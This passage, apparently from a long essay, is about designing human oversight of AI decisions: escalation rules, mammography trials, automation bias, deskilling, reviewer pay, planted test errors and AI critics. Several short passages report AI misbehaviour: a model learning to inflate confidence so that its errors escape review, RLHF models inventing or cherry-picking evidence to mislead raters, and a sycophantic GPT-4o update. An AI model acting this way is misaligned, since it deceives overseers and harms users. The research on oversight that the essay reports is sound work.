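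Suppose the 500 uncertain cases come in two equal groups, and the AI is right in 80% of each. In one group the documents are illegible, and reviewers are right in only 65% of cases. In the other, applicants have unusual family arrangements that reviewers understand well, and reviewers are right in 95%. Escalating all 500 cases doesn't reduce the total number of errors, because reviewers add as many in the first group as they prevent in the second. Escalating only the family cases prevents about 38 errors a day with half the labour. A confidence threshold can't separate the groups because the AI's confidence is the same in both.

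Learned deferral needs human answers to a wide range of cases, including those the AI normally handles, and the organisation has to keep collecting them as its staff and its AI change. People may also perform differently when the way they work changes. Agarwal and colleagues tested a method that predicts people's accuracy from their unaided record. For statements the AI rated as probably false, the method predicted that people would get 61% right, but people who saw that rating got 73%. A deferral model trained on one way of working can therefore send people the wrong cases after a change.

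### Disagreement between models

A second AI can reveal errors that the first makes with high confidence. The service runs both on every case and escalates the cases where they disagree.

Suppose the second AI is also right 98% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the first's. The two would disagree on 392 cases a day, including 196 of the first AI's 200 errors. If the reviewer spots 70% of those errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers, as before, daily errors fall from 200 to about 83.

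In practice, models trained on similar data tend to make some of the same mistakes. If half of each AI's errors are also errors by the other, they disagree on only 200 cases, and the service ends the day with 140 errors, including 100 shared errors that never reach the reviewer. The reviewer may also do worse than usual on cases where two good models disagree, so even this total is probably too low.

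### Fixed case types

An organisation can also list types of case that must always go to a person, such as payments above a certain amount. Staff can read these rules, argue about them and check whether the system followed them. The rules also still work when the AI is confidently wrong. But they cover only the dangers someone thought of, and they send many harmless cases to a person.

Importance alone is a poor reason to send a case to a person. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes a proposal in which AI handles routine cases and radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones. This makes sense if radiologists are better at critical cases, but if the AI is better, the rule gives the cases where mistakes do the most harm to the less accurate reader. High stakes justify spending more on a case, for example on a further test.

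### Complaints as fire alarms

Sometimes the person affected is the first to know that a decision was wrong. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for the US Congress to oversee government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators had good reason to prefer fire alarms, because on patrol they would spend much of their time on decisions nobody objects to.

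Random audits sample an AI's decisions whether or not anyone has seen a problem, while a complaints system directs reviewers to cases where someone has. Complaints also often include facts that neither the AI nor an auditor had. For example, a patient may know that the new tablets cause dizziness, or an applicant may know that the debt on file belongs to someone with the same name.

But complaints reveal only some kinds of error. Suppose half of the service's 200 daily errors are wrong refusals and half are wrong approvals. Even if everyone who was wrongly refused complained, the organisation would hear about only 100 errors, because people rarely object to an approval. Many who are wrongly refused won't complain. They may not know that an AI made the decision or what information it used, or they may lack the time or confidence to challenge it. A complaints system therefore needs clear notices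 and an easy way to respond. Even then, some harm will happen before anyone complains.

Applicants who were rightly refused also complain. As with vetoes, it is safer to check any new fact and run the case through the AI again than to let a less accurate human reviewer decide it. The applicant can still have a hearing with a person where dignity or the law requires one.

### Where an escalated case can go

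Escalated cases usually go to one reviewer, but a panel, a further test or a stronger model may be better. In breast screening, radiologists already discuss doubtful scans at a consensus conference. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which a high risk score from an AI could send a scan to this conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results while reading the scans, and this arrangement performed better than conventional reading in the study.

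*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHABot, a chatbot that answers questions from community health workers in India. When it can't answer, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The replies also improve the chatbot's knowledge base, so escalation can reduce the number of questions that need a person later.

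Some cases need more information more than they need another person's judgment. A sharper X-ray is more useful than a second opinion on a blurred one. When physicians in Utah did not agree to the AI's prescription renewals, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

A fast AI can also refer cases to a slower one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on actions by Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. A quick filter examines risky types of action, and a slower model that reasons step by step examines whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the slower model cut this to 0.4%. But the slower model also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, which raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a set of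 52 real cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program, may mean only the copies on their own computer. A better model may guess correctly more often, but the user knows what they meant. Similarly, a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one has the best claim to make that choice, however accurate the AI's prognosis. When a case depends on what someone wants, the system should ask that person, even if the AI is better at every technical part of the task.

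### Sorting mammograms by risk

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The comparison group had the standard two readings. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans had a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, which fits the trial's 44% fall in reading work.

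Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rate among 105,934 women as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women compared with 93.

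This 12% difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to show only that the new arrangement was not materially worse. Other results were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates.

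The programme did less reading and found more cancers, which is strong evidence for using an AI to decide which scans get a second opinion. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate* explains that the AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the sorting. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the AI cleared low-risk scans alone.

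Evidence from Norway suggests caution about letting AI clear low-scoring scans alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at scans from women who later proved to have cancer. A newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% with the older version, which MASAI used. For interval cancers the figure stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade helped mostly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some of the other interval cancers were probably not yet visible, but any visible ones would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule, and to nobody if the AI had cleared low scores alone.

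### When every diagnosis goes to a physician

Google's trial of AMIE, a medical chatbot, used a much broader fixed rule. AMIE could question patients by text but had to send anything that amounted to personal medical advice to a physician. After each conversation it drafted a case note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios.

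The physicians accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. They spent about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full text consultations in an earlier study. But independent physicians judged that the edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. When the reviewing physicians edited weaker drafts, written by doctors with only a few years' experience, they improved the diagnosis in 12.

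In the examples the researchers examined, physicians' edits consistently corrected details AMIE had invented and often added advice to seek more urgent care. Some edits only shortened long notes, and reviewers and judges may have disagreed about what makes a good note. In interviews, the reviewers said they wanted better ways to contact the patient, which could have given them facts that AMIE lacked.

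The trial supports asking physicians to check AMIE's facts and decide whether the patient needs urgent care, but it gives little reason to have them rewrite every diagnosis. Escalating every diagnosis involves no selection, so it brings back the problems of ordinary review, though it takes less time.

### Approval by habit

People who receive many harmless requests may stop examining them. Claude Code normally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove users were careless, since most commands are safe. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Users may judge plans more carefully, or they may know more about what they want than about whether a command is safe.

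A controlled test gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The automatic check missed only six of the commands that people stopped. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, while interrupting people for every harmless command. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and people whose files are at risk might do better. Even so, an approval step that misses more than four in five obvious dangers provides little protection.

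Anthropic now lets the automatic check decide most requests. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to the user. Requests that reach a person this way are rarer and more likely to matter. Researchers still need to test whether people judge them more carefully.

A falling rate of disagreement can also mean people have learned. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, across more than 100,000 scans. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient deaths didn't change. The radiologists may have learned that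 the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time to disagree. To tell these apart, a hospital could add cases with known answers and see whether radiologists still reject the AI's mistakes.

### Overloaded queues

Escalation also fails when cases arrive faster than people can decide them. Suppose the service's reviewers can handle 500 cases in an eight-hour day. In the simplest queueing model, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average time from arrival to decision is

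1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With 450 cases a day, this is one-fiftieth of a day, or about ten minutes. With 490 it is 48 minutes, and with 510 the backlog grows by ten cases every day. A team that looks slightly underused may therefore have just enough spare capacity.

Escalations are likely to surge at the worst times. If a bank changes its application form, the AI's confidence may fall below the escalation threshold for thousands of cases in one morning. Managers will then be tempted to lower the threshold, which clears the queue by letting the AI decide cases it has just flagged as doubtful. It would be better to decide in advance which cases can wait, which should go to another team and when the service should stop accepting new ones.

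Researchers have begun to build these limits into methods for assigning cases. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a schedule for radiologists that allows for the extra time they spend on cases the AI has misclassified and limits how long patients wait, including those the AI called negative. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites a form of learned deferral by Alves and colleagues that divides cases among several experts within their workload limits. A system that ignores workload will keep sending cases to the best reviewer until that person is so tired that another reviewer would do better.

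### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

When the AI's own confidence determines which cases reach people, the AI also controls what its overseers know about it. In the invented service, reviewers see the 500 doubtful cases but never see the 9,500 that contain the other 100 errors. If the AI starts making a new kind of mistake with high confidence, the queue doesn't change. If developers reward the AI for escalating less, it may learn to report higher confidence without becoming more accurate, and they may mistake the shorter queue for progress.

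The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that were not escalated. The service could draw 100 of them a day, in a way the AI can't influence, and mix them unmarked into the reviewers' queue. At five minutes each, they would add about eight hours of work a day. The reviewer would wrongly object to about ten of the 100, so the AI's answer should take effect as usual and a second person should examine any disagreement.

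About 1% of the unescalated cases are wrong, so reviewers whose verdicts are accurate would find about one error a day on average, or about 32 in a 30-day month. That is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points and to begin seeing patterns. The random cases also show how well people do on work that the AI normally keeps, and a learned-deferral model needs this information.

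Suppose the checks show that the AI reports 99% confidence on applications from people with foreign addresses but gets 4% of them wrong. The service could escalate all of these applications, whatever the AI's confidence. But this would improve accuracy only if the reviewers got more than 96% of them right.

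## Keeping overseers able to notice failure

Checking the cases that nobody escalated works only if the checkers can still recognise an error. That ability may fade once an AI does nearly all the work, because people get less practice, see so few errors that they stop expecting any, and learn to trust the system. An organisation could end up with overseers who have all the powers they need to intervene but can't tell when they should.

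### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails and take over when it does. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something unusual has happened, but the operator now gets less practice.

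Singh, Ghosh and Dai point out in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) that human skill is most valuable in cases where the AI reaches its limits, but people meet such cases less often as the AI takes over more of the routine work.

People are also bad at keeping watch for long periods. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Rest can restore attention, but it won't bring back a skill that someone has stopped using.

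### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone reviewing an AI that is right 98% of the time is looking for similarly rare targets, because only one output in fifty is wrong.

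In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that the effect came mainly from a change in how much evidence people wanted before reporting a target. People could still tell a target from the clutter about as well as before.

Someone who becomes readier to report errors will also report more errors that aren't there. Suppose the reviewer in the invented service becomes more alert and overturns 50% of the AI's errors instead of 35%, but also 10% of its right answers instead of 5%. By the veto formula, the change in accuracy is 0.02 × 0.50 − 0.98 × 0.10 = −0.088. The reviewer used to lower the service's accuracy by 4.2 points and now lowers it by 8.8. Alertness is therefore most useful where an objection only pauses an output or calls for a second look.

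### Trusting an AI that is wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can mislead even very experienced people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. With so many wrong suggestions, the radiologists had far more chances to grow suspicious than they would with a good AI.

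AI explanations seem to offer little protection. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Accuracy was 63.9% when the model also explained its predictions, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored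 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given sound recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they were planted, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult the AI. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so some of the gap between the groups reflects the benefit of good advice, not the harm of bad advice. The physicians given bad advice had more than 12 minutes per case, so time pressure is unlikely to explain why they were misled.

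These experiments planted errors in an AI that otherwise worked, whereas *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI that gradually broke down. In the trial, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All are described as physicians in the paper, though 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

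Participants were right 81.5% of the time in the first block and 58.3% in the last. While the AI was working well, they did worse than the AI would have alone. Once the AI began to fail, they did better than it did, but worse than people who judged the sounds without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

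Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. The researchers expected this to help, since a person who has already formed a view can compare it with the AI's. Judging first made no difference overall. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap in a single block could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests a benefit.

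The participants who judged first could still hear murmurs about as well as before, since their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so everyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. Their confidence in their own first answers had fallen sooner than their trust in the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

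The participants' first answers still contained evidence of the failure that most of them missed. Suppose someone working alone is right 80% of the time. They will disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time in about 26% of cases, with one that is right 60% of the time in 44%, and with one that is always wrong in 80%. If a hospital recorded doctors' first answers and its AI went from 90% right to always wrong, the rate of disagreement would triple, even if no doctor noticed the change. So it may be worth having people judge at least some cases before they see the AI's answer, so that disagreements can be counted. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

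The trial has limits. It took place in a laboratory, the participants had only the sound and a few facts about the patient, and the AI's performance collapsed within 40 cases. A real system might get worse slowly over months, which would probably be harder to spot.

A warning about the particular case does seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light gave them the opinion of three more AIs, so they may have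 had better information without being more vigilant.

### Whether AI use weakens existing skills

The most widely cited evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, where an AI can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared how 19 endoscopists performed without the AI before and after they began using it regularly. The share of these unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

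The study was observational, so it can't show that the AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result. For example, the endoscopists might have been busier in the later months, or the patients they examined without AI might have been less likely to have growths.

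Other studies haven't settled the matter. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with the AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but it was a retrospective study of just six endoscopists. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which set out to test the question in Norway, describes the evidence in either direction as scarce. One before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that AI deskills experienced doctors, but the possibility is plausible and serious enough to watch for.

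People who are still learning may be at greater risk. Singh and colleagues cite a study of high school students who solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, when they later had to work alone, scored below classmates who had never used it. They also cite programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library, gained little speed on average, and ended up worse at reading and debugging code without help. An organisation that gives all its junior work to an AI may keep good overseers for years and then find that nobody can replace them.

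How much work would people have to do to keep their skill? *The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a formula that builds on the work of Singh and colleagues. Let h be the share of cases a person works on and π the share in which the AI fails. Let φ be how much a person learns from dealing with a failure, and γ how much skill they lose for each case they leave to the AI. Skill stays level when learning balances loss, φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives

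h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose a person gains five times as much skill from dealing with one AI failure as they lose by skipping one case. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, the person has to work on 67% of all cases to keep their skill. If it fails in only 2%, they have to work on 91%, because there are fewer failures to learn from. For radiology, *The Institutional Window* puts the share at more than nine in ten. Taken literally, that figure means a department could hardly use its AI if it wanted its radiologists to keep their skill.

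That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If people learned a fifth as much from a case the AI got right as from a failure, the share in the 2% example would fall from 91% to 48%. If they learned just as much, it would fall to 17%. An organisation can therefore save a lot of labour by choosing cases people learn more from and by telling them afterwards whether they were right.

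### Why attention gets more expensive

Even a skilled overseer may have little reason to look carefully. In a model by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an employer has to pay people more to inspect an AI's work as the AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate and extend the model. The employer can't see how hard a reviewer looks, only whether the final output is right. The AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e), so the final output is right with probability

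1 − p + p·q(e).

If the employer pays R for each right output, a little more effort earns the reviewer an extra R·p·q′(e) and costs them c′(e). The reviewer stops where the two are equal, so the pay needed for a given level of effort is

R = c′(e) / (p·q′(e)).

Halving the AI's error rate doubles the pay needed.

Suppose a reviewer can either approve an output without looking or check it carefully, which takes effort worth 50 cents to them and catches 70% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong with probability p, checking raises the chance of a right output by 0.7p. The reviewer's reward for a right output, R, therefore has to be at least $0.50 / (0.7p) to make checking worthwhile.

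| AI's error rate | Pay needed for each right output | Careful checks for each error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7 | 14 |
| 2% | $36 | 71 |
| 1% | $71 | 143 |
| 0.1% | $714 | 1,429 |

The payments become absurdly large because the employer mostly pays for answers the AI got right. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything without looking still collects 98% of the maximum. Fining reviewers for errors would be cheaper, but the model doesn't allow negative pay, and few employees would accept a fine of hundreds of dollars for missing an AI's mistake. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payment rules based only on whether the final outputs are right can't avoid the problem, though the minimum cost they derive for such rules grows much more slowly.

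In Bastani and Cachon's model, the employer may respond by delaying a better AI, by choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or by relying on the AI alone and accepting its failures. The Wharton summary suggests a better option, an AI whose weaknesses people can predict. Suppose an AI has a 2% error rate and all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of its cases. The error rate in those cases is 20%, so the pay needed drops from $36 to under $4, and reviewers can skip the other cases.

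The model is too favorable to the reviewer in one respect, because its reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. The reviewer in the invented service makes more answers wrong than they correct. A bonus for accuracy would teach that person to approve everything, which would improve the ordinary results but leave nobody checking the AI's answers when it breaks down.

Paying reviewers for each error they catch avoids rewarding them for the AI's own successes. At a 2% error rate, a $36 bonus per catch would cost the employer only 50 cents per case on average. But at a 0.1% error rate, a reviewer who checks 96 cases a day would wait about three weeks for each bonus. Someone would also have to confirm that every catch was real, and false alarms would have to carry a penalty, or reviewers would do best by objecting to everything.

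### Planting errors to find

Airports deal with rare targets by adding artificial ones. Software inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray picture of a real bag. Screeners learn at once that it was a test, whether they report the weapon or miss it. Missing a fake weapon harms nobody, and the airport gets a record of how often each screener catches them.

Yin and colleagues propose the same approach for people who review an AI's work. The employer plants errors in a small, random share of the AI's answers and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however good the AI becomes. In the example above, planting errors in 5% of cases and paying about $14 for each one corrected would be enough to make careful checking worthwhile. That comes to 50 cents per case whether the AI's own error rate is 10% or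 0.1%.

In their tests on survey and protein data, this method combined with a better choice of cases cost roughly 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise results. However, the workers were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes. In a 2007 paper, Wolfe's group reported that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped real people keep reporting targets at a good rate when targets became rare again. A few minutes of such practice at the start of a shift might therefore partly replace planting errors all day.

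Planted cases also let an organisation measure its overseers, provided it counts false alarms as well as catches. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard should be able to show how often reviewers catch known errors. This is sensible, and most organisations could do it within weeks. A reviewer who sees five planted errors a day will see 50 in two working weeks. If they catch 35, their long-run catch rate probably lies between about 57% and 83%. Their verdicts on cases known to be right give the false-alarm rate. The organisation can then use both rates to correct audit results for the auditors' own mistakes.

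An error planted to test reviewers must never take effect. If a reviewer approves a false prescription, for example, the system has to withdraw it before it reaches the pharmacy, because a failure there could harm a patient. The organisation should tell staff that it plants errors, but not which cases contain them.

Choosing which errors to plant is also hard. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes. Altered answers may look unlike real mistakes, so reviewers could learn to spot the alterations instead. Past mistakes are realistic, but an updated AI may no longer make them, so reviewers who train on them may watch for the wrong errors. A high catch rate shows that reviewers are paying attention and can recognise the kinds of error that were planted, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a new kind.

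An organisation can run a drill modelled on the heart-sound trial to test whether overseers would notice a general breakdown. Overseers work through a set of old cases in which the AI's answers gradually get worse, and the organisation records how long it takes someone to raise the alarm. Because the cases are old, a failure to notice harms no patient or customer.

### Practising on copies of cases

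Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots were a little rusty at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft, but still competent. They had much more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same holds for people who oversee AI, they should spend their practice time working out answers from the raw evidence, which would help them much more than rehearsing how to use the override screen.

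Some employers already require unaided work. Singh and colleagues list several ways of doing this, including settings with no AI and a minimum number of unaided cases before a newcomer may use it. They also explain that output falls whenever the AI would have done the work better. If reviewers in the invented service stayed in practice by deciding 400 real cases a day themselves, at their unaided accuracy of 89.6%, they would give about 42 people a wrong answer each day, 34 more than the AI would.

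Reviewers can learn from their mistakes without harming anyone if they work on copies of real cases. The AI decides the real case, and its answer takes effect as usual. A reviewer gets the same file without the AI's answer, makes a decision, and then learns how it compares with the best available verdict, which comes from a later outcome or an expert panel. The reviewer's decision is used only for training.

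Copies also mean that the amount of practice doesn't have to grow with the size of the service. In the formula from *The Institutional Window*, people keep their skill by working on a share of all the cases, which would be thousands a day in the invented service. But skill belongs to individual people, so a team of ten needs only enough practice for ten, however many decisions the AI makes. The organisation can also choose the cases, so a practice set of 40 could include ten AI errors, whereas a random selection of 40 would contain about one.

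If each of the ten overseers worked through 40 copies a week at five minutes each, the practice would take about 33 hours of staff time a week, compared with 83 hours a day for skimming every output. Much of this may not be extra work, because an auditor who judges a sample of cases before seeing the AI's answers already gets the same practice. An organisation that shares its audit among all its overseers, instead of giving it to one specialist, gets both the error estimate and the practice from the same hours. The specially chosen practice cases shouldn't count towards the estimate, and overseers who are badly out of practice should train before they join the audit.

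No one knows whether 40 cases a week is enough, or whether 10 would do. An organisation can find out for its own staff by tracking their unaided accuracy on cases with known answers and adding practice when it starts to fall. It also has to protect practice time, because practice has no deadline and managers will be tempted to cancel it whenever the queue of real cases grows.

Breaks and rotation take more staff. Under European aviation rules, baggage screeners should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten. Keeping one screen staffed continuously therefore takes one and a half people, although the spare time can go to other duties. For overseers of an AI, those duties could include the practice cases, which are a better change from watching than another screen would be because they demand active thought. Rotating people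 between oversight and jobs where they still do the work themselves could maintain both attention and skill, but only while such jobs exist.

Employers may not pay for enough practice. Singh and colleagues note that workers can take their skill to another employer, so the firm that pays for practice doesn't get the whole benefit. Competition for staff can encourage firms to provide more of it, because people prefer jobs in which they learn, but in Singh and colleagues' model this mostly favours workers who are already skilled. Where the public depends on human backup, as in hospitals, a regulator could require each overseer to pass a regular unaided test, much as pilots have to.

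Copies work best when a file contains everything needed for the decision, as with a scan, a loan application or a written consultation. A doctor can review a recorded colonoscopy, but can't steer the camera or look behind a fold the original examiner passed. To keep those skills, doctors need a good simulator or some real examinations without the AI. If the AI improves detection, doctors working without it will miss things in some patients that it would have caught, so hospitals should have a second doctor watch or run the AI on the recording straight afterwards.

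## Letting AI do the checking, with people in charge of it

Practice keeps overseers' skills from fading, but it won't make overseers better than an AI that has overtaken them. An organisation could have a second AI check the first one's work, while people decide what it looks for, test how well it does and act on what it finds. AI developers have studied this kind of checking closely because they need huge numbers of judgments about AI outputs to evaluate and train their models.

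### How raters' mistakes get into a model

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters keep making the same mistake, the language model learns to produce the kind of answer that fooled them, and the error can then reach every user, whereas a reviewer who misjudges one loan application harms one applicant.

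Suppose raters approve 95% of right answers, 20% of wrong answers that sound hesitant and 40% of wrong answers that sound confident. A hesitant model that is right 70% of the time gets 72.5% approval. It can gain six percentage points of approval by raising its accuracy to 78% or by sounding confident, which is probably easier to learn.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in two tasks. Readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, and computing students had ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests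 people tend to try.

The models were small even for 2024, and raters with more time would have caught more errors. The training reward for programs also depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests, which stood in for human ratings. But a commercial model has shown a related problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward and said the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

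Researchers use the name scalable oversight for methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge unaided.

### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that reads an answer and lists what is wrong with it. It can help because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique.

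In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic called CriticGPT on computer code. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques partly by whether they caught those bugs. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique were more thorough than contractors working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. This is easier than searching the code for bugs, because a contractor can often run the program to see whether a reported bug is real.

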